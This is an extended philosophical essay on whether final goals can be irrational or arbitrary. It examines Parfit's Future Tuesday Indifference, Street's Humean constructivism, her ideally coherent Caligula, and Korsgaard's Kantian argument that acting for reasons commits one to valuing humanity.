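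Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, points out that someone can break Sullivan's principle in two ways. He may give weight to an irrelevant feature, as when he wants a free donut today rather than next week only because today is sooner. Or he may give a relevant feature too much weight, as when he wants the donut today because he overestimates how unpleasant the wait will be.

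The principle is hard to reject. If we replace the word "arbitrary" with its definition, the principle is that rational people do not prefer one thing to another because of differences that give them no reason to. Even a Humean could agree, but would add that whether Tuesdays give the indifferent man a reason depends on what he cares about. The dispute is therefore about which differences give reasons, and the principle does not settle that.

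Latham and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, set out arguments of this type in premises, which makes it easier to see where they can go wrong. In outline:

1. Preferences that are sensitive to irrelevant factors are objectionably arbitrary.
2. People's preferences about the timing of events are sensitive to a factor F.
3. F is irrelevant.
4. So those preferences are objectionably arbitrary.

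Researchers can test premise 2. Some philosophers argued that preferring pains to be in the past is arbitrary because people have this preference about their own pains but not about other people's. Recent experiments failed to find this difference, so the argument seems to fail. It is hard to see what experiment could test premise 3.

In *Unwanted Arbitrariness*, Bruers (2023) defines arbitrariness without mentioning reasons for preference. A choice is arbitrary if someone selects one thing from a set without using a selection rule, which is an if-then statement whose conditions determine the selection. This definition is precise, but the people in Parfit's examples don't seem to choose arbitrarily under it, because each has a rule. The Tuesday man's rule is that if a pain will come on a future Tuesday, he ignores it. The altruist has a rule about a mile, and the man from Pisa has one about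 a tower.

Bruers recognises that a definite rule can still be arbitrary. He objects that "If you are white, you may take the seat", a definite rule about seats on a bus, refers to one skin colour arbitrarily chosen from many. So he requires a further rule for selecting the conditions in the rule, and rules of a still higher order for selecting that one. This looks like the regress that makes final goals seem ungrounded, with rules in place of goals.

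His principle, however, condemns only *unwanted* arbitrariness, where at least one person cannot consistently want the consequences of the choice. People who would lose their hospitals to the man from Pisa could complain on this ground. But that would be a moral objection to being treated in a way they can't accept, and it wouldn't show that he has reasoned badly about what to want. Bruers adds that someone who can't avoid unwanted arbitrariness may still choose, as long as he tolerates other people choosing differently.

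People accused of drawing an arbitrary line can also try to redescribe what they prefer. The philosopher Craig Callender doubts we could ever find a real person who cares about timing purely for its own sake, since an earlier donut is also more certain and involves less waiting. He rejects principles like Sullivan's for this reason. Smartt answers with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home, which seems circular. But Maurice says staying home is cowardly only if he has turned down a mountaineering trip. "Home" then covers two different outcomes, so his preferences aren't circular.

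If people could always split outcomes like this, nobody would ever violate transitivity. Broome responds that some differences are too slight to justify a preference. The philosopher Jamie Dreier says instead that a redescription may be false, since there is a fact about what Maurice really prefers. Smartt thinks there are also facts about people's preferences about time, so the difficulty of finding out what someone prefers is no reason to give up the principle.

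If Broome is right, we can't apply even a consistency rule such as transitivity without judging which differences justify a preference, so the Humean loses his distinction between requiring consistency and criticizing goals. Dreier's solution preserves that distinction because it relies only on facts about what Maurice prefers.

### Differences of time and of person

The charge of arbitrariness can also extend to preferences about time. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a mere difference in when something happens is no reason to care more or less about it. Brink (2010) explains in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* that this view still allows people to discount the distant future because it is uncertain. It also allows timing to matter if it affects how good a life is as a whole, for instance if a life that improves is better than one that declines.

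In *Rationality and Time* (1983), Parfit asks how an egoist could defend this view. He imagines a man called Proximus, who knowingly postpones pains at the cost of making them worse. The best objection to Proximus is that a pain hurts no less for coming later. But Parfit calls this argument "a two-edged sword", because a pain also hurts no less for being someone else's. If Proximus may not consider when a pain occurs, it is unclear why the egoist may consider who feels it. The egoist can say that other people's pains don't hurt *him*. Parfit answers that this shows only that times and persons are different, not that a difference between persons gives reasons while a difference between times doesn't.

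Brink describes a traditional answer that appeals to compensation. Someone who puts up with the dentist today will enjoy the benefit himself later, while someone who suffers for a stranger's sake may get nothing back. The difference is real, but Proximus could reply that he doesn't care much about distant compensation, and the egoist would then need to show that he should.

Parfit also argues that most people do care when a pain occurs. He imagines waking in hospital with no memory of the last few hours. Either he had an operation yesterday that hurt for ten hours, or he will have one later today that will hurt for one hour. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours yesterday, and few of them think this is irrational, though Sullivan does. Campbell notices that this is in tension with another of Sullivan's principles, that a rational person prefers her life *going forward* to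 go as well as possible. On that principle the patient should hope for the long operation, since he would then have no pain to come. Campbell suggests that the principle should refer to the person's whole life.

In *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, Phillips (2021) argues that both sides are wrong, because a preference of this kind is neither rational nor irrational. Her argument is roughly this:

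1. A preference is open to rational assessment only if the person could, in principle, represent both options adequately and judge from this how much each is worth to him.
2. To judge how bad a pain would be for him, he has to imagine it from the inside, as happening now.
3. To prefer the long operation because it is over, he has to represent it as past.
4. No coherent representation can show the same pain as both present and past.
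5. So the preference is not open to rational assessment.

The patient might try to compare two whole lives, one with ten hours of pain and one with a single hour. But that would ignore which pain is past, which is what his preference depends on. Imagining a memory of the operation wouldn't help either, because remembering a pain isn't the same as having had it.

Step 4 is true, but everything may not have to go into one representation. The patient could imagine the operation as happening now to learn how bad it was, and then bear in mind that it is over. Phillips thinks someone who switches between the two is imagining two different possibilities, and so never represents the option he is supposed to assess. She admits that the best response to her argument may be to reject one of its premises.

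Even if Phillips is right, the Tuesday man can still be criticised. She allows that a bias towards the near future can be irrational if we define it by what people do, because they can act to get the nearer good. The Tuesday man can also act on his indifference, by booking the more painful operation. The Pisa goal is not about time, but her argument does suggest that the charge of arbitrariness may not apply to some preferences, much as Parfit thinks that nobody can be irrational for hating cold showers.

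### The comparison with science

The writer who came up with the Pisa case compared the man's goal to a scientific theory that depends on an arbitrary line. Suppose a theory says that metals expand when heated, except on Tuesdays. Even if nobody had ever heated a piece of metal on a Tuesday, scientists would prefer the theory without the exception. One way to make this exact is to give theories with shorter descriptions a higher initial probability, and then to adjust for the evidence:

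$$P(T\mid D)\propto P(D\mid T)\,2^{-L(T)}$$

Here $D$ is the data, $P(D\mid T)$ is how probable the theory $T$ makes the data, and $L(T)$ is the length of the theory's description in binary digits. An exception that takes ten more digits to describe makes a theory 1,024 times less probable before the data is considered. If metals behaved strangely enough on Tuesdays, the theory with the exception could still end up more probable.

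To apply the same idea to goals, let $h(p,t)$ be how happy person $p$ is at time $t$, and let square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them is true and 0 if it is false. Here are four goals in order of the length of their formulas, with the value of a life measured by the happiness in it:

1. Value nothing more than anything else: $U=0$
2. Value all happiness: $U=\sum_{p,t}h(p,t)$
3. Value happiness except on Tuesdays: $U=\sum_{p,t}h(p,t)\,[t\text{ is not on a Tuesday}]$
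4. Value only lives that began near Pisa: $U=\sum_{p,t}h(p,t)\,[p\text{'s life began within five miles of the Leaning Tower}]$

The critic says that valuing happiness except on Tuesdays is worse than valuing all happiness, because it needs an extra condition. But by the same measure, valuing all happiness is worse than valuing all outcomes equally, which needs no account of people or happiness. For someone with that goal, every action has an expected utility of 0, so he has no more reason to give his sister penicillin than to withhold it. His preferences still satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, since he is indifferent between all lotteries. If simplicity were the only test, total indifference would be better than every goal that anyone actually has, including the critic's.

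Scientists don't face this problem, because evidence rules out theories that are too simple. "Nothing ever happens" is a very short theory, but it is inconsistent with the data. For the comparison to help the critic, something must similarly count against total indifference.

He could exclude it and look for the simplest goal that ranks some outcomes above others. But valuing all *un*happiness is nearly as simple as valuing all happiness, since it adds only a minus sign. Maximizing the amount of hydrogen in the universe may be simpler than either, because hydrogen is much easier to define exactly than happiness.

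A more promising idea is to treat a person's other desires as the evidence. The Tuesday man wants to avoid pain on every day except Tuesday. A general desire to avoid pain would unify and explain these desires, as a law of nature explains its instances. A defender of Parfit can therefore argue that the man's desires would be more coherent without the exception. The defender can extend this to someone who cares only about himself and his friends, by arguing that a general concern for human well-being would help to justify the concern he already has. This approach has the advantage of starting from what the person himself wants.

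But the man's indifference to future Tuesdays is as much a fact about him as his concern for Wednesdays. If we judge a general desire to avoid pain by how well it fits his actual desires, it fits every day except Tuesday. He could instead remove the exception by ceasing to care about his future at all. He would then have fewer desires, and they would be just as coherent. It is also hard to say where generalising should stop. Someone could extend his concern from his own happiness to everyone's, then to that of animals, then from happiness to all emotions, and finally to every feature of every object, at which point he would favour nothing in particular. To stop at happiness, he needs a reason to think that happiness is special.

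The critic might instead treat people's considered intuitions as evidence. Agony, for example, seems bad to almost everyone, whatever day it comes on. This makes sense for a realist about reasons, who thinks there are facts about what is worth wanting and that such intuitions are a guide to them. Simplicity could then help him choose between accounts that fit the intuitions equally well. A Humean doesn't think there are any such facts for simplicity to help find. So the comparison with science works for those who already accept that goals can be correct or incorrect, but it gives a Humean no reason to accept this.

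### Simplicity and language

Another difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. In English, "value all happiness" is half as long as "value nothing more than anything else", but it is longer when written as a formula.

In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about scientific predictions, using the invented word "grue". Say that a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" means the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects the ones still in the ground in 2050 to be blue. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "green" is simpler, because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2050,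 or if it is bleen and nobody does.

The same trick works with goals. A language could have the word "sappiness" for happiness on any day except Tuesday, and "tappiness" for happiness on Tuesdays, but no word for both together. Its speakers could say "value all sappiness" in three words. To describe valuing all happiness, they would have to say "value all sappiness and tappiness", and they might wonder why anyone would lump the two together.

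Computer scientists have a partial answer. For any two programming languages, there is a fixed limit to how much longer the shortest description of something can be in one than in the other. For very long descriptions, that difference hardly matters. But the descriptions of valuing all happiness and valuing all happiness except on Tuesdays differ by only a few symbols. The limit can easily be larger than that, so the choice of language could still determine which description is shorter.

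Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used it in so many past predictions. "Happiness" is likewise better entrenched than "sappiness". But this is a fact about the history of a language, which could have gone differently. If entrenchment were the only thing favouring the critic's goal, his preference for it would look accidental.

### Which differences matter

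A defender of Parfit can reply that counting symbols was a mistake. Every preference distinguishes some outcomes from others, but preferences needn't all be equally arbitrary, because only some distinctions matter. If there are reasons to want anything, the defender can say, there are surely reasons to prefer happiness to misery, but it is very doubtful that there are reasons to prefer pains on Tuesdays. On this view, the Tuesday man is wrong to treat the day of the week as significant. The totally indifferent man is also wrong, because he ignores a difference that matters.

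This deals with total indifference, and with "sappiness" as well, and the defender doesn't have to show that every possible mind would agree.

But even on this reply, nobody can tell from a goal's form alone whether it is uneven. The man from Pisa treats everyone born near the tower alike, so a critic who calls his goal uneven has already judged that birthplace doesn't matter. If there are facts about which differences matter, the critic may well be right. But a Humean who denies that there are such facts will not be persuaded, because he rejects the critic's judgment about birthplace.

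The charge is more effective when the person accused shares the judgment. If the teacher with the alphabetical bias agrees that surnames are irrelevant, he can hardly defend the bias. The Tuesday man is a harder case. Parfit says the man has no belief that would help justify his indifference, but it is not obvious that he needs one. A football supporter may admit that his club is no more deserving than its rivals and still badly want it to win, and few people would call him irrational.

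Parfit could try to treat the supporter's loyalty as a matter of taste, like a love of cold showers. That wouldn't excuse the Tuesday man, because tastes concern what an experience is like for the person who has it, and pain on a Tuesday feels just as bad to him as pain on any other day. But taste probably doesn't explain the supporter's loyalty either, because he may want his club to win a match whose result he will never hear.

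## Street's view that reasons come from each agent's own values

Street would say that when Parfit calls the day of the week no reason to ignore a pain, he leaves out whose reason it would be. She thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person already values, so nobody can say whether Tuesdays matter to the man without knowing what else matters to him. On her theory, people still often misjudge their own reasons, because their other values imply something they haven't noticed.

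### When a judgment about reasons is true

In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Street says that a fact is a reason for an agent A to do something when, and because, the judgment that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons" (quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*). A judgment fails this scrutiny if it conflicts with what A's other judgments imply, given the facts about the world.

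*Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog post that summarises Street's paper, gives the example of someone who wants to be a doctor but claims to have no reason to study chemistry. The reasoning goes like this:

1. She judges that she has a reason to become a doctor.
2. She can't get into medical school without studying chemistry.
3. To judge that one has a reason to pursue an end is, in part, to judge that one has a reason to take the necessary means.
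4. So her judgment that she has no reason to study chemistry does not withstand scrutiny, and it is false.

Step 2 is a fact about medical schools, whether or not she has heard of it. So she could be sincerely and confidently wrong about her own reasons for years. Someone could correct her without appealing to values she doesn't hold.

Step 3 matters because Korsgaard had complained that Humeans take the requirement about means for granted. Street thinks this requirement describes what judging that one has a reason involves, so it isn't an extra rule that someone might want a reason to follow. If a student understood that medical schools require chemistry but saw no reason at all to study it, we would doubt that she really thought she had a reason to become a doctor. This leaves room for weakness of will, because the man who stays at home with toothache can judge that he has a reason to visit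 the dentist and still fail to go.

Street does not think that mere desires commit people in this way. The blog post describes a man who will die of a diseased leg unless a surgeon amputates it. He can want both to live and to keep the leg without making a mistake. But if he judges that he has a reason to go on living, he can't consistently judge that he has no reason to have the operation. One reader objected that the man's desire to live is simply stronger than his desire to keep the leg, and that this explains the case just as well. The post's author replied that Street uses "desire" for a passing conscious whim, and that a richer definition would make the distinction unnecessary. If so, Street's view is quite close to that of Williams, whom Guardo also classes as a Humean constructivist.

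Sometimes an agent's judgments conflict and it isn't obvious which should take priority. Street suggests first looking for a view the agent already has, perhaps unstated, about how to trade off the values involved. If there isn't one, the more fundamental judgment should take priority, which is usually the one that affects more of the agent's life. If neither method works, there may be a real dilemma, but she suspects that many apparent dilemmas come from not knowing enough.

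A critic might object that Street's theory explains reasons in terms of judgments about reasons, so it wouldn't help anyone who didn't already know what a reason was. Street answers that everyone is familiar with the experience of valuing something, and that a reason can be explained by combining this experience with an account of what judgments about reasons involve. The blogger was not persuaded and suggested adding an evolutionary and physiological account of how valuing arose. But it isn't clear that Street's theory needs this, since it is meant to identify which judgments about reasons are true, and it can do that for people who already make them.

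The man from Pisa can be wrong by Street's standard. If he pays for a neighbour's operation because he thinks she was born in Pisa, but she was born in Milan, he had no reason to pay. If he also judges that his wife's life matters, and she comes from Naples, he has a conflict to resolve. But if he has all the facts and no such conflict, his goal still gives him reasons, even though nothing further justifies it.

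### Ideally coherent eccentrics

Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses imaginary people whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. They know all the relevant facts and are perfectly consistent, but their final goals are bizarre or cruel. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, imagined a man who devotes himself to counting blades of grass. Another philosopher, Allan Gibbard, imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible.

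Philosophers often use characters like Caligula as counterexamples. They say that if a theory implies that Caligula has conclusive reasons to torture people for fun, something must be wrong with the theory. Guardo confirms that Street's theory implies this, and Street accepts the implication.

She tries to make it easier to accept by asking us to imagine these people in full. The name "Caligula" suggests a human being, and nearly every human who tortured people would have other values that counted against it. Ancient writers report that the real emperor adored his sister Drusilla. If he thought her pain mattered because of how it felt to her, scrutiny might have led him to give up his judgment that a slave's pain gave him no reason to stop.

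An ideally coherent Caligula can't love anyone, feel any pity that he takes seriously, or wake up the next morning wishing he had done something else. Without these attitudes, he is less like an emperor than like an intelligent creature from another planet that hunts humans for sport. Street thinks that he is still horrifying, but that our sense that he must be making a mistake has faded.

Part of the remaining difficulty may be the wording. Saying that Caligula has conclusive reasons to torture people sounds like giving him permission. A commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) reports that Street responds by separating moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. We can then say that what Caligula does is morally wrong, and deny only that its wrongness gives him any reason to stop.

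The same reader, who signs as Angra Mainyu, saw a difficulty. If whether something is immoral depends on people's values, it seems that Caligula would stop being a bad person if everyone's values changed, which is hard to believe. But if it doesn't depend on anyone's values, there seem to be truths about value of the kind Street denies. The reader concluded that a constructivist should probably say that there are moral facts independent of what anyone values, but that these facts don't by themselves give anyone reasons. "Cruel" might work like this. Caligula is cruel whatever anyone thinks of cruelty, but he could agree that he is and still have no reason to change.

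It is less clear how much we should trust the fading of an intuition. Suppose someone described a perfectly coherent man who believes that the Earth is flat and has an answer to every photograph and every voyage around the world. As we heard more about him, we would better understand why he believed it, but we would be no less sure that he was wrong. A realist about reasons can say that Caligula is like this man, and that getting used to Caligula isn't evidence that he is right. Street can reply that there is a planet for the flat-Earther to be wrong about, whereas the dispute is over whether there is anything similar for Caligula to be wrong about. So her method may weaken an objection to her theory, but it can't do much to establish the theory.

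A fuller description also risks changing the case without anyone noticing. Critics think this happens in Street's treatment of Future Tuesday Indifference.

### The man whose selves are at war

Street distinguishes two ways of imagining the Tuesday man. In the first, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he doesn't mind the agonising operation booked for the next day, and on Tuesday he minds it terribly. This fits Parfit's statement, quoted in the forum essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, that on every Tuesday the man "cares in the normal way about what is happening to him".

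On Monday, such a man pays for the operation. He knows that he will try to escape in the morning, so he also has a reason to hire someone to lock him in the clinic. On Tuesday, he offers the guard double to let him out. Street compares this to a war between different agents who take turns in one body. If this seems wrong to us, we may be reacting to how the Monday self treats the unwilling Tuesday self, rather than to a mistake in his reasoning.

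On Street's theory, a man who doesn't care on Monday about the agony he will feel on Tuesday need not be making a mistake. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, places her among the philosophers who think that only a person's present concerns give him reasons. On that view, Tuesday's agony gives the man no reason on Monday to avoid it.

Sobel's transfer principle would rule this out. Sobel points out that a person lasts through time. Shemmer replies that the birthday he will have in ten years is his, but he needn't celebrate it today. He also imagines learning that he will lose all his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich, and he doubts that he would have to start working now towards a fortune he doesn't want. These examples seem to show that the principle needs more support than the fact that a person lasts through time, but they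 don't show that agony is as easy to set aside as a future desire for money.

Shemmer thinks people's future reasons sometimes count now and sometimes don't. People are often wrong about what they care about, so they can have good reason to adopt stable policies towards their future instead of relying on how they feel at the moment. A young climber who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff may say he couldn't care less about ending up in a wheelchair, but he may have misread himself. Street could criticise the climber on the same ground, since his judgment would conflict with others he holds. But Parfit says the Tuesday man's indifference is "a bare fact", so there may be no hidden concern for the man to have missed.

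The British philosopher James Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, explains why a person divided like this seems so much worse off than most of us. People have to live with what their earlier selves did, so their outlooks at different times need to agree to some extent, much as neighbours' outlooks do if they are to live together. In an example he borrows from the English writer G. K. Chesterton, a man who wants a blue world and paints one blade of grass a day will make slow progress, but he will make none if he changes his favourite colour every day. Lenman thinks that someone this changeable may be perfectly good at logic but is bad at living.

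Lenman also describes creatures that don't need this kind of agreement. They eat plankton, which is always plentiful, and at each moment they care only about that moment. He concludes that a person who didn't care about having a stable outlook would be very odd, though not necessarily irrational. Unlike the plankton-eaters, the Tuesday man cares a great deal on Monday about Wednesday, so he can't avoid dealing with his Tuesday self.

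### Indy, and a third reading

Street's second version of the case leaves out the war. She calls the man in it Indy. Some odd evolutionary history has given him a psychological cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain but isn't troubled by it, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. He doesn't dread Tuesday's pain beforehand or regret it afterwards. It makes good sense for Indy to have his operations on Tuesdays, just as it does for other people to have theirs under anaesthetic.

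In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Richard Chappell (2009) agrees that Indy seems reasonable but denies that he has Future Tuesday Indifference. If Indy were locked in a dungeon and lost count of the days, he might notice one morning that pain no longer bothered him, and infer that it was Tuesday. Since his detachment would come before his belief about the date, he may simply prefer to have pain when it won't make him suffer, as almost everyone does.

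Chappell therefore proposes a third reading. This man's psychology doesn't go through a weekly cycle, and his preferences don't reverse at midnight. He is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays because they are Tuesdays. If he wrongly thinks that it is some other day, pain feels as bad to him as it ever does. Chappell then offers him a choice between two sessions on a machine that can produce any experience:

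- intense suffering on Tuesday, after the experimenters have convinced him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain
- moderate suffering on Wednesday

A man with Future Tuesday Indifference will choose the intense suffering. Chappell asks whether Indy, Street's example, would do the same. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable. Either way, Street has not described someone who is both reasonable and indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

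Her best reply is probably to give up Indy and defend the man who chooses the intense suffering. He chose it knowing exactly what it would feel like. While the machine is running, he thinks he has every reason to make it stop, but only because he thinks it is Wednesday. When he finds out the real date, he doesn't regret his choice and would make it again. His judgment inside the machine rests on a false belief, as does that of Williams's man, who thinks the bottle contains gin. Once we correct for that, his judgments about reasons all agree, so Street's theory gives no grounds for criticizing him.

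She could also ask what would happen if someone told him the date in the middle of the session. If his distress then disappeared, he would be a lot like Indy, except that a belief would trigger his detachment. If he still judged that the agony was a reason to stop the machine, he would be disagreeing with the self who chose it, and the case would again be a war between selves. He might instead go on screaming while sincerely judging that he had no reason to want it to stop, but it is hard to know what that judgment would mean.

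This reply has the unpleasant implication that a man who is suffering intensely may have no reason to end it, because of the day of the week. Filling in the details may have made the conclusion about Caligula easier to believe, but the more clearly we picture the man on the machine, the worse his choice looks. Chappell seems right that Indy's good sense does nothing to show that genuine Future Tuesday Indifference is reasonable. But he relies on intuition when he calls the third man irrational, and Street can say that this intuition comes from Chappell's own values, in which suffering matters on every day of the week.

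### What others may do about Caligula

It might seem that if Caligula makes no mistake, nobody has any business interfering with him. Street's theory doesn't imply this. Imagine a woman who can lock Caligula out of the room where he keeps his victims, and consider two judgments:

- The victims' suffering is a reason for her to lock the door.
- The victims' suffering is a reason for Caligula to leave it locked.

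On Street's view, Caligula's intended victim has reason to keep him out because this follows from what she values. Her reason doesn't depend on whether Caligula has reason to stay out, and he has none, since nothing he values supports it. She can therefore have conclusive reason to lock the door even though he has conclusive reason to break it down. She would be wasting her time trying to argue him out of it unless she could find something he wanted more.

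The forum opponent took much the same position about the man from Pisa, but Street's theory lets him say a little more. He needn't treat his opposition as just one desire conflicting with another, because his judgment that he has a reason to oppose the man can be true or false. It may be false if he has misunderstood the man's plans, or if his own values would condemn the methods he intends to use.

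Lenman gives a similar defense of condemning such people. His example is a thoroughly awful person whose values remain consistent with one another all his life. When Lenman condemns this person, he is expressing his own values, which include much more than consistency. He adds that every society will contain a few psychopaths and crooks who refuse to cooperate, and that the police exist to deal with them.

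Some people will feel that this gives up too much. When they say that Caligula must stop, they mean that *he* has a reason to stop, and not only that they have a reason to stop him. Carla Bagnoli, who defends Kantian constructivism, argues that Street's version can't make sense of ethical judgments that claim authority over everyone. This seems to be a real drawback, since many people believe that everyone has a reason not to torture, whatever they value. If Street is right, Caligula has no such reason, and they will have to give up that belief. They can still oppose torture, since their opposition didn't depend on Caligula's agreeing.

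### Whether one's own values come to seem optional

A person who accepts all this may feel that he might as well have had other values, if Caligula's are no more mistaken than his own and he has his own only because of how he happened to begin. In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Street accepts that our relationship with morality is contingent in this way. She doesn't think that pure practical reason leads everyone to morality. People agree about reasons as much as they do because they share a human nature and start from similar values.

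A value can be contingent without being optional. A mother who met her son's father at a party she nearly missed could easily never have had that son to love. She can know this and still be unable to treat her love as something she may drop at will. To decide whether to drop it, she would have to consider what she cares about, and her son is among the things she cares about most.

She might try to step back from all her values at once and ask whether she has any reason to love him. Street holds that there are no facts about reasons apart from the standpoint of someone who already takes some things to be reasons. On this view, her question has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether Florence is further away if nobody says what it is further away than. The worry gets its force from mistaking this lack of an answer for the conclusion that she has no reason to love him.

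The blogger exapologist seems untroubled by this. He thinks human beings have the fundamental values they do because that is how we are made, and he still holds that those values give us weighty reasons to act. But someone who had always cared about justice because he thought the universe required it might care less on learning that it didn't, even though Street's theory doesn't imply that he should.

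Cases are harder when a person could move from one coherent set of values to another. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* describes a surgeon called Mark, who has spent his life learning to help the sick. Someone offers him a large sum to botch an operation, with almost no risk that anyone will find out. Nearly everything Mark values gives him reason to refuse. But he could also abandon his old values, take the money and become someone with different values who would approve of what he had done. The paper can conclude only that needing such a complete overhaul is a considerable reason against it.

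On Street's view, Mark has only his present values to judge by when he gets the offer, and they condemn both the botched operation and the plan to become someone who wouldn't mind it. His later approval gives him no more reason to accept now than a stranger's approval would. But the same reasoning would let a bad man refuse to become better. Lenman's example is Derek, who falls in with neo-Nazis as a teenager and later grows out of it. The older Derek relies on his present values to dismiss his younger self as unreasonable. Lenman sees no vicious circle in this, because we can examine any of our values only with the help of the others. But the younger Derek, if he was coherent enough, could have dismissed the older one just as confidently. Street can still call the change an improvement by her own values.

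Guardo discusses another way the theory might undermine itself. If every truth about reasons holds only from some standpoint, and Street's theory is itself a claim about reasons, then perhaps it too holds only from some standpoints. A realist could then say that the theory is false from his standpoint and remain a realist. Street replies that her theory follows from every standpoint, including the realist's, because her argument from evolution uses only assumptions that he must accept.

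Guardo thinks this claims too much if, as Street also holds, reasons for belief depend on the believer's standpoint. He imagines a woman who usually believes what her evidence makes likely, but who thinks people shouldn't draw conclusions that would make them severely depressed. Concluding that most of her value judgments very probably have nothing to do with the truth would severely depress her, so she can ignore the part of Street's argument that threatens realists with this result. Guardo doesn't find this very worrying, since real philosophers who believe in objective reasons don't reason this way. If he is right, Street may be able to convince every realist she is likely to meet, but she has to admit that a coherent eccentric could have conclusive reason to reject her theory.

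Some constructivists look for a middle position that relies more on the values that people share. The American philosopher Julia Driver, whom Bagnoli quotes, suggests that social beings take the well-being of others to give them at least some reason to act, perhaps as a matter of psychological necessity. Concern for others would then be much less accidental than a taste for a football club, and Driver's suggestion might apply to every human being. It wouldn't apply to a Caligula who lacked that psychology. To show that he too has a reason to stop, a constructivist would have to find it in something that even he can't do without, such as his capacity to value things and act on those values.

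## The Kantian view that reason rules out some goals

Kant thought that reason supplies a law for everyone who acts, so someone like Caligula could be mistaken by a standard he already accepts. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) gives the best-known modern argument for this view. She tries to show that anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity, in others as well as in himself.

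If she is right, valuing humanity is a final goal that isn't arbitrary. No further goal supports it, but it is still grounded, because a person who gave it up would have to give up all his other reasons too. It also wouldn't be accidental the way loyalty to a football club is, since no change in his upbringing could have left him with reasons but without this commitment.

### From reflection to humanity

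Korsgaard starts with a difference between people and other animals. A dog that wants a biscuit goes after it, but a person can step back and ask whether wanting a biscuit is a reason to take one. Once she has asked, she has to decide. Korsgaard says the word "reason" refers to "a kind of reflective success", so a desire gives someone a reason if she endorses it when she reflects.

A person reflecting on her desires needs some way to decide which to endorse. A realist would say that she can simply see that some things are worth wanting. Korsgaard replies that people believe in such facts only because they are already confident that morality's claims are justified. If something else makes a desire a reason, we can ask what gives that thing its authority, and so on without end.

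Kant argued that a free will must act on some law, but that nothing outside the will can impose one. The only requirement on this law is therefore that it be a law. From this he derived the categorical imperative, which is to act only on principles that one could will to be laws.

By itself, this requirement excludes very little. Korsgaard distinguishes it from the moral law, which requires people to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. An egoist also has a law, but it covers only the interests of his own life. Someone who does whatever he feels like has the law that the desire of the moment is a reason, and the man from Pisa can have a law about a tower.

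Korsgaard thinks people choose among possible laws by relying on a *practical identity*, a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living. Suppose a psychiatrist is tempted at dinner to tell a funny story about a patient. She keeps quiet because she thinks of herself as a psychiatrist, and psychiatrists don't betray their patients' confidence. Most people have several identities, such as friend, parent or member of a religion. Many are accidental, and a person can give some of them up.

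The argument then moves from these identities to humanity:

1. A person who reflects needs reasons in order to act.
2. She has reasons only if some practical identity matters to her.
3. She needs a practical identity because she is a human being, which here means an animal that reflects on its desires.
4. Once she sees this, she can ask whether it matters if such animals live up to their identities. If she answers no, her own identities lose their authority and she has no reasons left.
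5. So if she is to act at all, she must value her own humanity.

A psychiatrist could resign, become a gardener and still have reasons for what she does, but if she stopped being a creature that needs reasons, she would have none.

Korsgaard illustrates this with people who say that we should see ourselves as members of particular communities because our lives are meaningless without such ties. Someone who argues this way is speaking on behalf of all human beings, who need communities of some kind, and not only out of loyalty to his own. His local ties now matter to him partly because he is human, so he already treats being human as a source of reasons.

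Even so, step 5 is open to doubt. A gloomy composer might think that symphonies matter and that he doesn't. Korsgaard, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, says that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, and so worthy of rational pursuit, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. The composer relies on his own judgment that symphonies are worth writing, but giving someone's judgment authority is different from valuing the person. Tennis players can let an umpire decide whether a ball was out without caring about the umpire. The composer could also deny that symphonies are good absolutely, and say only that he has reason to write them.

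### From oneself to others

So far, the argument concerns only the value that a person places on her own humanity. One way to extend it to other people is to appeal to consistency. If my humanity makes my desires into reasons, yours must do the same for your desires. Korsgaard admits that I can accept this without treating your reasons as my own, just as two passengers who want the last seat on a train can each agree that the other has a perfectly good reason to take it. She adds that even if the appeal to consistency worked, it would show only that I owe it to myself to respect you, not that I owe it to you.

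To extend her argument from oneself to other people, Korsgaard therefore needs the claim that reasons are public, which she defends by comparing reasons with the meanings of words. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that they could not, even in principle, communicate to others. Suppose I name a sensation "S", and the only test of whether I am having S is that I feel like saying "S". Then I can never use the word wrongly, so it doesn't mean anything. Korsgaard thinks that a reason, like a meaning, requires someone to lay down a rule and someone who might fail to follow it. Within one person, these are the self that thinks and the self that acts. But she argues that if I can bind myself by a rule, it must be possible for me to bind someone else in the same way.

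She thinks this happens all the time. If I call your name in the street and you walk on, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel you owe me an excuse. When a student asks a teacher for a meeting and they agree on a time, they seem to be reasoning together. It would be odd to say that each consults private reasons and then announces the result.

Korsgaard's most important example is a stranger who is tormenting you. You ask him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He realises that he would resent it and would think the other person obliged to stop. Since he would think this simply because he is a person, he has to admit that you can oblige him too. He might reply that he is himself and you are not, but Korsgaard says the argument never really fails in this way, because if he hears your words as speech and not as noise, he has already acknowledged that you are someone.

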